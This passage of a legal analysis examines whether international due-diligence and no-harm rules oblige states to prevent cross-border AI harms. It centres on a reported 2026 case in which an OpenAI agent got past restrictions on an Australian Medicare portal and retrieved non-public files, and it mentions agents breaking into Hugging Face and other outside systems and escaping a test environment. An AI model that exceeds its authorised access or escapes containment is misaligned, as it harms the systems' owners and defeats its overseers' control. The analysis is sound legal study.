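Another argument for widening the no-harm rule starts from the people it would protect. Angelet argued on Verfassungsblog in 2024 that humans are entitled to the same protection as the environment, so states must take care not to injure people anywhere, whatever their nationality. The ICJ has not yet drawn that conclusion, though it would be odd if a state had to protect a foreign river from a company's activities but not the people living beside it. Governments' statements on cyberspace offer the argument little support. The EJIL: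 Talk! post notes that, of the governments supporting a binding cyber duty, only Costa Rica and Norway relied on the rule about cross-border harm. The others relied overwhelmingly on *Corfu Channel*, which requires knowledge.

### The International Law Commission's new project

The International Law Commission took up due diligence as a separate topic in 2025 and appointed Penelope Ridings, a New Zealand lawyer, to lead the work. Ridings asks, in a lecture announcement, whether the ICJ has "opened the door" to a general customary duty not to harm the rights and interests of other states, or has kept due diligence as a standard tied to particular duties. Her first report, of March 2026, surveys the field but does not settle the question.

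In July 2026, commission member Mario Oyarzábal proposed treating the no-harm rule as the broad foundation and the duty of prevention as its more specific form in environmental law (*Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, 2026). The threshold of significant harm and the duty to carry out an environmental assessment would belong to the duty of prevention. Due diligence would be the standard for judging whether a state had complied.

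This would help an AI claimant only in part. The broad foundation could cover AI, but the detailed duties to assess and notify in *Pulp Mills* and the 2001 articles would not automatically apply. A court would have to establish that they apply to AI, or explain why a state cannot show due care without them. Oyarzábal himself warned that extending environmental law to international law in general might distort it.

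The commission will probably not settle this soon, since its articles on prevention took more than twenty years.

### Three AI harms under the two rules

The 2001 articles are limited to physical consequences, and how that limit applies to software is unclear. On a lenient reading, the harm must be physical but can have any cause. On a strict reading, the activity itself must also have a physical quality, as running a chemical plant does, and the harm must result from that quality. The commission's commentary supports the strict reading. According to the commentary, a stockpile of weapons is covered because it might explode, but the weapons' possible use in a war does not count as a consequence of the stockpiling.

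Suppose terrorists use a model to design a virus and release it in the country where the model was built, and the virus kills people abroad. The harm is physical and significant, so on the lenient reading the no-harm rule applies to the developer's activity, and the state of origin should have required safeguards before the model's release. On the strict reading, the developer's activity looks like the stockpile, since the deaths depend on someone else deciding to use the model as a weapon. The claimant could cite the ICJ's climate opinion, in which the court said states should consider the downstream effects of major projects. But burning oil is the expected use of an oil field, and a language model isn't expected to be used for terrorism. The state would find it harder to escape responsibility for the laboratory where the terrorists made the virus, because work with dangerous pathogens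 is plainly a physical activity.

Under *Corfu Channel*, the release would be contrary to other states' rights if private attacks count. The difficulty would be showing that the state knew about the attack. The affected state would have a strong case if the police had ignored good evidence of the plot, but a weak one if the government knew only that models were getting better at biology, because general awareness of a danger is very different from knowledge of a particular act. Ireland's preventive version might help, but it still requires an identifiable risk that someone intends to cause harm.

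Suppose an AI agent running in one country shuts down another country's electricity for a week in winter. *Corfu Channel* fits this case best because the affected state can trace the attack, notify the state of origin and demand that it stop the agent. The Czech Republic said in 2024 that serious interference with critical infrastructure can meet the threshold of harm even without physical damage, and the Netherlands does not require it either.

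The affected state would still have to say which of its rights was violated. CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* reports that New Zealand does not think territorial sovereignty prohibits every unauthorised intrusion or every cyber activity with effects in another state. A week without electricity is much more serious than an ordinary intrusion, so this requirement would probably not be a large obstacle.

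The duty to stop the agent would not help people who had already died when heating and hospital equipment failed. The affected state would need the no-harm rule for protection in advance. The rule applies on the lenient reading, which counts those deaths as physical consequences, but not on the strict reading, because the harm comes from the agent's instructions and not from any physical property of the computers running it. A rule that covered a leaking chemical plant but not software able to cause just as many deaths would be hard to justify. Norway's position avoids this result by applying the rule to hazardous activities whatever their nature.

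Suppose trading systems built on a frontier model all sell another country's government bonds at once, and that country's pension funds lose $100 billion. The limit to physical consequences excludes this harm on either reading. *Corfu Channel* probably does not help the affected state either, because the trading is lawful and no state has a right to a particular bond price. If an AI agent instead stole the money from the country's central bank, the state of origin would have a wrongful act to stop, and the affected state could at least argue that the theft violated its rights.

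*The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace*, a book on how the rule applies to hacking, describes economic harm as "an emerging category" of significant cyber harm. Costa Rica extends the no-harm rule to non-physical harm and gives online incitement and disinformation as examples. A government with strong protections for free speech is unlikely to agree to that. If a court removed the rule's limit to physical harm to deal with AI trading, the rule would also cover harm from banking crises and interest rates. A narrower change could cover sabotage and theft by software but exclude ordinary economic policy, though states have not yet agreed on one.

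## The OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI, an American company, got into non-public files on an Australian government website. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself, and OpenAI had asked this one to research public spending on medicine. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), a Reuters report, says this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The damage was small, but the incident is a useful test of the no-harm rule because a private company's activity in one state affected another.

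### From June to November

Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, used the portal to publish statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister gave to parliament on 23 November. OpenAI was using an internal model without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. This happened at around four or five in the morning on 19 June in Australia. It was still 18 June in the United States, which is probably why TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives that date.

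According to TechRadar, OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, almost two months after it happened, while looking for misbehaviour in its models' past activity. On 10 September, 83 days after the access, it emailed Services Australia's inbox for tip-offs about security flaws. Staff began to deal with the email a day and a half later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI explained the month between discovery and notice by saying it had been "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*).

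Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 24 September, Australian time. OpenAI apologised within days and promised an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament at a hearing on 6 October and described new internal controls, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered in September.

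### Whose conduct it was

If Australia brought a claim against the United States, it could not simply treat the agent's intrusion as an act of the United States. *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security article based on work by the nonprofit Partnership on AI, accepts that agents' actions are not directly attributable to a state. OpenAI was running its own evaluation, and no published account suggests that the US government ordered it.

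The answer would be different if an American intelligence agency had been running the same agent. Nuno Marques, who researches law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, points out that the acts of state bodies are attributable to the state even when those bodies exceed their instructions. He argues that a state that deploys an AI system in cyberspace becomes responsible for the reasonably foreseeable results. The United States could not then defend itself by saying that the agent had done something nobody asked it to do.

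Because a company ran the agent, Australia would have to complain about something the US government failed to do. Just Security says that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow companies to develop and deploy agents on their territory, and that this duty covers malfunctions as well as deliberate misuse. The claim is open to dispute because the United States denies that states have established a general duty of this kind for cyberspace.

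Australia could complain that Washington let a company run an agent on the open internet without the usual safeguards, and that it did not make the company report what the agent had done. The evidence for the second complaint is good. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, another Reuters report, says that OpenAI and Anthropic, a rival developer, acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to notify victims.

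On the first, Washington could reply that unauthorised access to a computer is already an offence in the United States. That law is poorly suited to careless testing. In eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, an AFP report about a later attack by OpenAI's models, the law professor Ryan Calo doubts that a prosecution would succeed, because prosecutors would have to show that the company was at least reckless. Washington could also point to the few laws that govern AI developers directly, but it would have to show that they dealt with this danger.

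### Whether the harm was significant

OpenAI told Services Australia by email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, or deleted any data. ITPro reports that the agent viewed aggregate statistics and internal file names. The Associated Press adds that the information later became public. Albanese described the hack as minor, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, and a lawyer for the United States would certainly quote that description.

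Harm only has to be more than detectable to count as significant, but it is hard to see how viewing some Medicare totals meets that threshold. The detailed duties in the International Law Commission's 2001 articles would not apply, because the intrusion had no physical consequences.

Australia could instead add up its costs, including what it paid for an investigation and a review involving several agencies. 24-ore's *Australia forcon mbikëqyrjen e inteligjencës artificiale pas shkeljes së faqes qeveritare*, an Albanian news report, says the government has permanently closed the portal and is moving the public data to another site. But the flaw existed before the agent found it, and Australia would have had to fix it eventually.

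The case law on such costs is mixed. The Trail Smelter tribunal refused to compensate the United States for the cost of investigating the smoke, but only because the treaty did not cover that cost. In 2018 the ICJ awarded Costa Rica about $236,000 for expenses caused by Nicaragua's works on Costa Rican territory, but the court had already held those works unlawful. Australia might therefore recover its costs after proving a breach, but it is much less clear that those costs could count as the significant harm it needs to prove.

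New findings could still weaken the United States' position. TechRadar reports that the agent may also have affected systems at a national health institute, a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and the health department in Victoria, though nobody had confirmed this as of September. If the agent copied patient records from one of them, the harm would be much easier to prove.

Otherwise, Australia's best reply is that a state can break the no-harm rule by failing to take precautions against a risk, whether or not harm follows. The ICJ's climate opinion supports this view. An agent that gets around restrictions on a statistics portal to answer a research question might do the same on a hospital's network, where it could disrupt treatment. Australia would still have to show that the US government should have seen the danger in June.

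### What Washington could have known in June

There is no sign that the US government knew about the intrusion while it was happening. OpenAI did not know, and a state is not automatically presumed to know what a company on its territory knows. A claim about June would therefore fail under *Corfu Channel*, which requires knowledge. The intrusion had already ended by the time anyone in Washington could have found out about it.

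It would also be awkward for Australia to claim that the United States should have prevented an intrusion it did not know about, because that would go further than Australia's published position on international law in cyberspace. Australia says there that a state which is aware of a wrongful act coming from its territory, and able to end it, should take reasonable steps to do so. It also accepts that a state cannot reasonably be expected to prevent all malicious use of computers on its territory.

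The no-harm rule is more promising because it also covers what a state should have known. Marques would judge AI incidents by objective standards such as foreseeability, because the opacity of AI systems may make it impossible to tell whether the officials who used them intended the harm. If a state deploys a system without adequate testing, safeguards or supervision, he would treat the results of the system's predictable behaviour as foreseeable. He is writing about systems that states deploy themselves, but a similar test could apply to a regulator that lets companies deploy AI systems.

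There were general warnings before June. Just Security had listed loss of control and errors that spread between connected systems among the dangers of agents, and had said the harm could easily cross borders. An advisory under Australia's own Protective Security Policy Framework, which sets security rules for its government agencies, was available by late May and warned that frontier AI was creating a "vulnerability storm" for organisations with old or badly maintained systems. Australia could argue that if officials in Canberra could foresee the risk, so could officials in the country where the leading developers are based.

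But a government could foresee that AI would make hacking easier without foreseeing that an agent with an ordinary research task would hack a government without being told to. The eNCA report says that OpenAI had not anticipated its models' escape from a test environment in July. In the same report, Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, said that no AI agent had previously broken out and hacked other people on the internet. OpenAI's surprise does not prove that the danger was unforeseeable, since the company may have been careless too, but it makes it difficult to show that a government with less information should have foreseen the danger.

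If the US government never asked developers what their agents were doing, Australia has a better argument under the climate opinion's duty to seek information. But OpenAI found the intrusion only in August, so the US government would not have learned of it in June even under an excellent reporting law. It would have needed to require developers to monitor their agents while they were running, and Australia would have to explain why a reasonable government would already have done so.

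### Whether better measures would have prevented it

Marques distinguishes factual causation, which means the harm would not have happened without the conduct in question, from legal causation, which means the connection is direct and foreseeable enough to justify holding someone responsible. When the complaint is about an omission, a court has to imagine what would have happened if the state had acted.

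The result depends on which measure the court considers. A duty to report incidents would not have stopped the agent, although it could have saved Australia most of the month between 11 August and 10 September. A rule against giving an agent open internet access unless it has working safeguards, or a person approves its riskier actions, would have been much more likely to stop it. The agent tried one agency without success before turning to the next, so a supervisor would have had some warning. But the supervisor might not have noticed in time, because OpenAI was reviewing billions of runs when it finally found this one.

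In its 2007 genocide judgment, the ICJ held that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, and that it did not matter whether Serbia's best efforts would have succeeded. But the court awarded no compensation, because Bosnia had not shown with enough certainty that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had done its duty. If a court applied that approach here, Australia could win a declaration of breach, but probably not compensation, without proving that better American rules would have stopped the agent.

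Washington would also blame Australia's security. HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters* says that protection at the agency fell short of current best practice. IDM's *ANAO Report finds Cybersecurity shortcomings* describes an earlier audit that found Services Australia only "partly effective" in designing procedures for managing cyber incidents. The audit is better evidence about the slow response than about the break-in. Under the law of state responsibility, an injured state's own negligence can reduce its compensation, but it does not excuse the other state's breach.

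An Australian claim for compensation would be weakest on harm, because there is little to compensate. Foreseeability would be the bigger problem if Australia sought only a declaration that the United States had been careless. Australia would probably lose on the facts of June 2026.

### After the July disclosures

The same intrusion would be a much stronger due diligence case if it happened in December. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while pursuing a goal in a cybersecurity test. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during testing. Sibenco, a law firm, lists these among four disclosures in just over two weeks. According to ITPro, OpenAI revealed six more instances of misbehaviour by agents in September, shortly before the Medicare case became public.

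Because these disclosures came after 18 June, they show what Washington should know now but not what it should have known then. Calo told AFP that, now that such incidents have begun to happen, it "shouldn't be so hard" to prove that a similar one was foreseeable. He was talking about lawsuits against companies in American courts, but the point applies equally to a government. Washington has also had more general notice. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* refers to guidance from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, on the main security risks of AI agents.

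Suppose an agent from an American laboratory enters a New Zealand hospital's booking system in December 2026 and cancels a week of operations. The harm is significant. The US government could no longer describe the event as a freak accident, because it knows that agents under test have entered outside systems several times, that more than one company is involved, and that one of the victims was a foreign government.

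The sliding scale would then require more care than in June, because the harm is more likely. At a minimum, a careful government would have found out which developers were running agents with internet access and without their normal safeguards. It would also have required them to contain or supervise those agents, keep usable records and report break-ins quickly. When a report named a foreign victim, the government would have passed the warning to the victim's government, since the ICJ held in *Pulp Mills* that a company's notice does not fulfil a state's duty to inform.

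These steps cost little compared with training a frontier model, and none of them requires a government to ban anything, so doing nothing is difficult to defend. The US government would still be entitled to some time, since nobody could reasonably expect Congress to pass a law in the week after the Hugging Face disclosure. But officials could have asked every major developer to search its past records and warn any victims. OpenAI's search found the Australian intrusion in three weeks.

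Potential victims have to learn from the disclosures too. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, warned organisations not to assume that agents would always behave as intended (ASD, 2026). In a second notice on 11 August, it told organisations providing online services to consider that agents might find and exploit their weaknesses "at speed and scale". If a hospital ignored advice like this, the United States would have a reason to ask for lower compensation.

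### Who could decide a claim

The ICJ can hear a case between states only if both have consented. A state can consent in advance to a wide range of cases by filing a declaration, and Australia has one in force. A state can also consent in a treaty, by agreeing to submit a particular dispute, or by accepting a case after another state has filed it.

The United States filed a declaration accepting the court's general jurisdiction in 1946. Nicaragua relied on it in 1984 to sue over American support for armed rebels and the mining of Nicaraguan harbours. When the court decided that it could hear the case, the United States stopped taking part, and in October 1985 it gave six months' notice that it would withdraw the declaration. The withdrawal did not affect the pending case, which the United States lost in 1986. It has not accepted the court's general jurisdiction since.

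Australia cannot use its own declaration against a state that has not filed one. It would need a treaty that lets the ICJ decide disputes and covers the failure to supervise a software company, and no obvious candidate exists. The two governments could agree to arbitrate, as Canada and the United States did in the Trail Smelter case. But Canada had already accepted responsibility for that damage, and the present US government rejects all outside control of AI.

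Even a judgment might have little effect. The winning state can ask the UN Security Council to enforce it, but the United States has a veto, which it used in October 1986 to block a resolution calling on it to comply with the judgment in Nicaragua's case.

A state can take countermeasures without going to court. Australia could, for example, suspend a duty it owes the United States under a trade agreement until the United States complied with the no-harm rule. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, Australia would normally first have to call on the United States to comply, give notice of the measure and offer to negotiate. The measure could not involve force, and it would have to be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible.

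Those conditions would leave Australia few useful countermeasures. The intrusion ended in June, so Australia would have to aim its countermeasures at something the United States could still correct, such as a continuing failure to regulate or a refusal to repair the damage. A proportionate response to a minor intrusion would also be too small to change American policy. And if a tribunal later decided that the United States had broken no duty, Australia's countermeasure would have been illegal.

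Australia has safer ways to apply pressure. It could stop its agencies from buying OpenAI's products, provided that this broke no trade commitment. That would be unfriendly but lawful, so Australia would not need to prove that anyone else had broken the law.

An advisory opinion avoids the problem of consent. The UN General Assembly can put any legal question to the ICJ, and the United States has no veto in the Assembly. The court may decline to answer, but it has never refused a request from the Assembly. In 2019 it gave an opinion on Britain's separation of the Chagos Islands from Mauritius, even though several states argued that giving one would amount to settling a dispute without Britain's consent.

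The Assembly would do better to ask what duties states have when AI systems under their jurisdiction may cause significant harm abroad. The answer would apply equally to China and any other state with AI companies. If the Assembly asked instead whether the United States had mishandled the Medicare incident, the United States could object strongly that this was a lawsuit in disguise, and the judges would have to find disputed facts without its help.

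The climate opinion came 28 months after the request, so an opinion on AI requested in January 2027 might come in about May 2029. It could also disappoint the states that asked for it. The judges might say that the no-harm rule does not extend to software, or they might fail to agree. In 1996 the court could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. A similar result on AI would be worse for a country like Peru than leaving the question open, because governments could quote it for decades.

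### What Australia did instead

In the months after the incident, Australia publicly complained about OpenAI, not the US government. Albanese raised the matter with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Press coverage up to the start of December does not mention a legal claim against the United States by Australia or any other government, although governments sometimes raise such matters privately.

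The review also kept to practical questions. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* covered whether Australia's own laws, reporting rules and network defences were good enough. It also mentioned Australia's work towards common international standards for reporting safety incidents. Even if voluntary, those standards could later help a court judge due diligence.

The government released the review's recommendations but not its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The recommendations include considering a requirement that companies report misbehaving models within a fixed time and a new offence of failing to prevent an AI system from causing harm. The government also plans an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties, with legislation due in 2027. HeadTopics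 reports that the agent broke no current Australian law and that the police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The Associated Press, however, called the legal position unclear.

Foreign Minister Penny Wong told the Senate in November that Australia had helped shape the international order on nuclear non-proliferation and online safety, and that "with artificial intelligence, we intend to do it again" (Information Age's *AI making foreign interference 'faster, cheaper', Wong warns*).

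For now, domestic law is the quicker route. OpenAI wants to do business in Australia, so an Australian regulator can fine it without a court having to decide whether the United States was careless. But a developer with no customers, staff or property in Australia could ignore a fine, and its agents could still reach an Australian government website. Australia would then need the developer's home government to act.

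## Frontier AI development before any harm

The hardest case for the no-harm rule is a training run that has hurt nobody. Unlike Australia, a state worried about such a run has no intrusion to complain about. Suppose an American company is about to train a model that might help terrorists engineer a virus, or might escape the company's control. Some experts put the chance that it contributes to mass deaths abroad at one in a thousand, some put it much higher, and others think the idea is science fiction. Peru's government has no influence over the company and wants to know whether the rule requires the United States to act now.

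Lawyers can argue for such a duty from human rights law or from the no-harm rule. The arguments have different weaknesses, so a claimant would probably use both.

### Precaution and the right to life

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. The three law professors, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, rely mainly on human rights law, not the no-harm rule. Their argument runs as follows:

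1. AI may threaten humanity's survival, and scientists disagree about whether it does.
2. The precautionary approach is a general principle of international law, so this disagreement does not excuse delay.
3. Every state has a duty to protect human life, including from dangers that private companies create.
4. Read together with the precautionary approach, that duty covers grave threats that remain uncertain.
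5. States must therefore regulate the development of AI now.

To show that the threat is serious, the article cites a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers in which over a third of respondents thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey asked only whether such a catastrophe was plausible, so it is weaker evidence than it sounds. The article adds that these respondents put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, but that figure seems to come from a different survey. Still, experts genuinely disagree about the threat, which is all the argument needs.

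The claim that precaution is a general principle is easier to challenge. Precaution developed in environmental law, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that some authorities would limit it to that field. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst wrote in 2007 that its reach in general international law was "restricted to the environment". In 1998 the appeal body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), ruling on Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef, said that outside environmental law the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation".

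They reply that governments already use precaution elsewhere. Treaties on chemicals and biotechnology refer to it. A WTO agreement lets states provisionally restrict a food while the evidence about it is insufficient, and an EU court has held that precaution also covers health and consumer safety. They add that precaution was always partly about protecting people. The UN's 1972 Stockholm Declaration called both the natural and the man-made environment essential to human well-being and even to the right to life. If the purpose was to protect people from new technologies that nobody fully understands, leaving out AI would be arbitrary.

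The reply has a gap, because most of the examples from outside environmental law allow a state to act under uncertainty but don't require it to. For example, a trade rule may allow France to ban a suspect food without obliging it to do so. The article bases a duty to act largely on the Rio Declaration and the Seabed Chamber's opinion, which both concern the environment. EU law does require action on uncertain health risks, but only from EU institutions and member states. The article describes the precautionary principle's exact meaning as unclear and sets out the weaker reading, under which precaution only justifies restrictions. Under that reading, Peru could defend a ban on a risky American model in a trade dispute but could not demand anything of the United States.

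### How uncertain a threat to life can be

The right to life helps to fill this gap because it extends beyond the environment and binds states under customary law as well as treaties. States must take active steps to protect people, although the right does not bind AI companies directly. This duty can cover dangers that do not come from human beings. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated the right by failing to protect a town from mudslides.

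The court has sometimes required a high degree of certainty. In *Osman* (1998), a case about police protection for a family, it asked whether the authorities knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk" to someone's life. A risk of AI catastrophe whose probability is disputed would not meet that test.

Druzin and colleagues answer that the law has since changed. The UN Human Rights Committee monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main global treaty on those rights. It says that states must exercise due diligence against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, and that a state can violate the right to life even if nobody dies. Yuval Shany, who led the writing of the committee's statement, said that last-minute intervention comes too late. The European Court has also applied the duty to dangerous activities such as running a waste site or a reservoir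 near people's homes.

These precedents help an AI claimant less than the article suggests. The European Court decided the waste-site case after a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul had killed 39 people. An expert report had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier, and nobody disputed that methane could explode. The article also cites *Billy v Australia*, in which islanders expected rising seas to make their homes uninhabitable in 10 to 15 years. But the committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. The US government could also argue that it has time, but it would have to show that it was using that time.

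### People in other countries

Peru has a further problem, because human rights treaties generally protect only people within a state's own jurisdiction. The article relies on the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which said in 2017 that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad if the activity that caused it originates in the state's territory. Druzin and colleagues think that this "clearly" applies to any threat to life, including AI.

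It is unclear whether human rights treaties require states to protect people abroad from the risks of AI development. The Inter-American Court's 2017 opinion concerned environmental damage, and the United States never joined the American Convention on Human Rights, which the court was interpreting. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to hear complaints by six young people in Portugal about the emissions of other European states. It was concerned that states would otherwise owe treaty duties to people almost anywhere in the world. The United States has long maintained that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers only people inside its territory, and China has signed the Covenant but never ratified it.

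This also weakens one of the article's practical reasons for choosing human rights law, which is that courts and monitoring bodies already exist to hear complaints. No international human rights court can hear a Peruvian's case against the United States or China. She could petition the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights about the United States, but the commission can only make recommendations.

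If the duty applies, it is fairly demanding. The European Court's cases on dangerous activities require states to regulate their licensing, operation, security and supervision, and to make practical safety measures compulsory. Druzin and colleagues would add duties to keep assessing the risks and to investigate and prosecute when an AI system kills people, but they leave the form of regulation to others.

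Critics say governments should wait. The law professor John McGinnis argues that the benefits of AI are certain while the existential risk is speculative, and that regulators will know more later. The article replies that "cost-effective" measures in the Rio Declaration refers to finding the cheapest way to protect people, not to deciding whether they are worth protecting. It also notes that Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, makes an exception for possible catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

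McGinnis's objection is weak against inexpensive measures such as testing a model for dangerous biological knowledge. It is stronger against the article's suggestion that governments keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand their possible harms. Nobody fully understands any frontier model, so this would amount to a ban. The article concedes that reversing the burden of proof lacks enough international support, and the ICJ rejected such a reversal in *Pulp Mills*.

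### Due diligence applied to AI

In *'Handle with Care'*, Coco and Dias (2024) apply to AI the "patchwork" approach they had earlier applied to hacking. Much of the chapter is about weapons, but they argue that the *Corfu Channel* duty and the no-harm rule also cover civilian AI.

Their most useful point is that a state can foresee harm even when it cannot predict exactly how an AI system will behave. AI systems are known to be able to fail in situations they were not trained for, so a state that lets a company use one in such a situation should know that it might cause harm. They give the example of a company in state A that uses facial recognition on ethnic groups in state B that the software was not trained to recognise. By the same reasoning, a government cannot excuse itself by saying that nobody could have predicted what a frontier model would do, because knowing that the model is unpredictable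 is enough reason to require tests.

On one reading, the broader no-harm rule would require the utmost care against even the slightest chance of a malfunction in an AI system that controls power in a nuclear facility.

But Coco and Dias also hold that a state does not breach either duty until harm occurs. A breach of the no-harm rule, they add, also requires that the state of origin has failed to compensate the victim. They have support from the ICJ, which said in its 2007 genocide judgment that a state is responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide actually takes place. On this view, the United States could not yet be in breach over the training run, however careless it had been.

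They wrote the chapter in 2021, four years before the ICJ said in its climate opinion that a failure to act may be wrongful whether or not it causes harm. Their view also allows a procedural claim, because they describe the duty to carry out an environmental impact assessment as one that requires a specific result. A state can breach this duty by failing to produce an assessment before a project starts, as the court found Costa Rica had done.

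The chapter lists what a diligent state might do:

- have impartial experts assess a system throughout its life, starting when developers conceive it
- require mechanisms that let people override the system or shut it down
- train the people who supervise it, since untrained supervisors tend to defer to the machine
- have an independent body audit it before approving its use
- pay for research into its risks, and co-operate with other states

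Coco and Dias recommend that states avoid machine learning, and perhaps return to older, rule-based programs, if nobody can explain how a system reaches its decisions. That would now rule out every frontier model, and a court would be unlikely to treat it as ordinary care when no major government follows it.

### A low probability of disaster

The argument from the no-harm rule is independent of the right to life and starts with article 2 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, which defines risk to include a low probability of disastrous harm. Under the commission's commentary, the test is objective and depends on the danger that a properly informed observer saw or should have seen. New scientific knowledge can therefore bring an activity under the rule even if the activity seemed safe when it began.

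A virus that killed a million people in other countries would be disastrous on any definition. Peru would have to point to plausible indications that the model could contribute to such an outcome, but would not have to show that the outcome was likely. The United States would then have to ensure that someone assessed the danger before the company went ahead, and require precautions in proportion to it. Waiting for the first victims would defeat the purpose, because a company cannot recall copies of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) once it has published them.

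The Institute of International Law's *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025) gives this argument some support. The Institute is a private association of international lawyers, so its resolutions are not binding, but courts and governments take them seriously. The resolution defines risk in almost the same way as the 2001 articles and adds long-term impacts. It requires a state to have the risk assessed before permitting an activity if there are "plausible indications" that the activity may cause harm. The state must also take precautions if the harm may be serious or irreversible.

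The resolution's notification rule would suit frontier AI particularly well. The 2001 articles require notice to the states likely to be affected, whereas the resolution requires a state that learns of a risk to notify all other states. It also lets any state complain of a breach, so a country like Peru would not have to prove that it was in more danger than other states.

The resolution, however, protects only the environment of the high seas, the deep seabed and the atmosphere outside national airspace. It uses "environment" to mean natural elements such as water, air and wildlife, so it would not cover an epidemic in Lima. A claimant in an AI case can use it only by analogy, to show that eminent lawyers still include improbable disasters in the duty of prevention. Brunnée was one of its two rapporteurs, so the resolution is not wholly independent support for her reading of the climate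 opinion.

The US government could argue that "low probability" suits a dam or a reactor, whose failure engineers can model, but that the probability of losing control of an AI is unknown. This would be a stronger reply than pointing to the resolution's narrow scope. However, neither Article 2 nor the Seabed Chamber's test of plausible indications requires a calculated probability, and a state cannot know that a risk is negligible if nobody has assessed it. These points are convincing grounds for a duty to assess the model. They are less convincing grounds for a duty to stop the training run, which would cost far more and rest on the same limited evidence.

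Peru's case is therefore stronger on engineered viruses than on loss of control. Everyone agrees that viruses can kill millions and that some terrorists have sought biological weapons, so the dispute is about how much a model would help them. In either case, Peru would still have to overcome the objection that the 2001 articles cover only physical consequences.

### Scientific evidence as a trigger

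In the climate case, the ICJ relied on the IPCC for its account of the danger. IPCC scientists review the published research, and governments then approve the summary of each report line by line. A government that has accepted a finding can hardly deny it in court.

The nearest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, chairs it, with contributions from about 100 experts. The first edition, published in January 2025, recorded that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others considered it modestly likely but worth attention because it would be so severe. Peru could use this to show plausible indications of danger, though not a consensus, since an official scientific review found that serious experts believed in the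 danger.

The second edition, published in February 2026, has better evidence on biological weapons. It reports that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices make such weapons. Because these findings concern particular models and come from companies with a commercial interest in finding no such risk, a government that has read them would struggle to claim that it had no warning.

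But governments do not approve the report's text as they approve the IPCC's summaries, and the United States did not endorse the second edition, so American lawyers would be free to dispute its findings.

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals and report every year on non-military AI, without recommending particular policies. If the Assembly asked the ICJ for an advisory opinion on AI, the panel's reports would be an obvious source for the judges. But the United States voted against appointing the members, and no government is bound to accept the panel's findings.

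Neither body can yet do for AI what the IPCC did for the climate. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC said that scientists could not yet clearly separate human influence from natural variation, and it did not call human influence unequivocal until 2021. It could also check its predictions against measured temperatures, whereas nobody can measure the frequency of a catastrophe that has never happened. AI models also change within months, and developers hold much of the evidence.

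In 1991 Vanuatu's UN ambassador told the negotiators of the first climate treaty that small islands could not wait for conclusive proof, because "the proof, we fear, will kill us" (quoted by Druzin and colleagues). Governments included the precautionary approach in the treaty they agreed in 1992, before they were certain about the climate. Peru can argue for precautions on AI today but not yet for a stringent standard, so its position is closer to Vanuatu's in 1991 than in 2025.

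### The European Union

If the duty exists, a court would look at what states have done about the risk. As of late 2026, the EU, the United States and China all have some relevant rules, but none makes a company get permission before a training run. All three therefore fall short of the prior authorisation that the 2001 articles require.

The most complete law is the EU's AI Act, which has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. It must also test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide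 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

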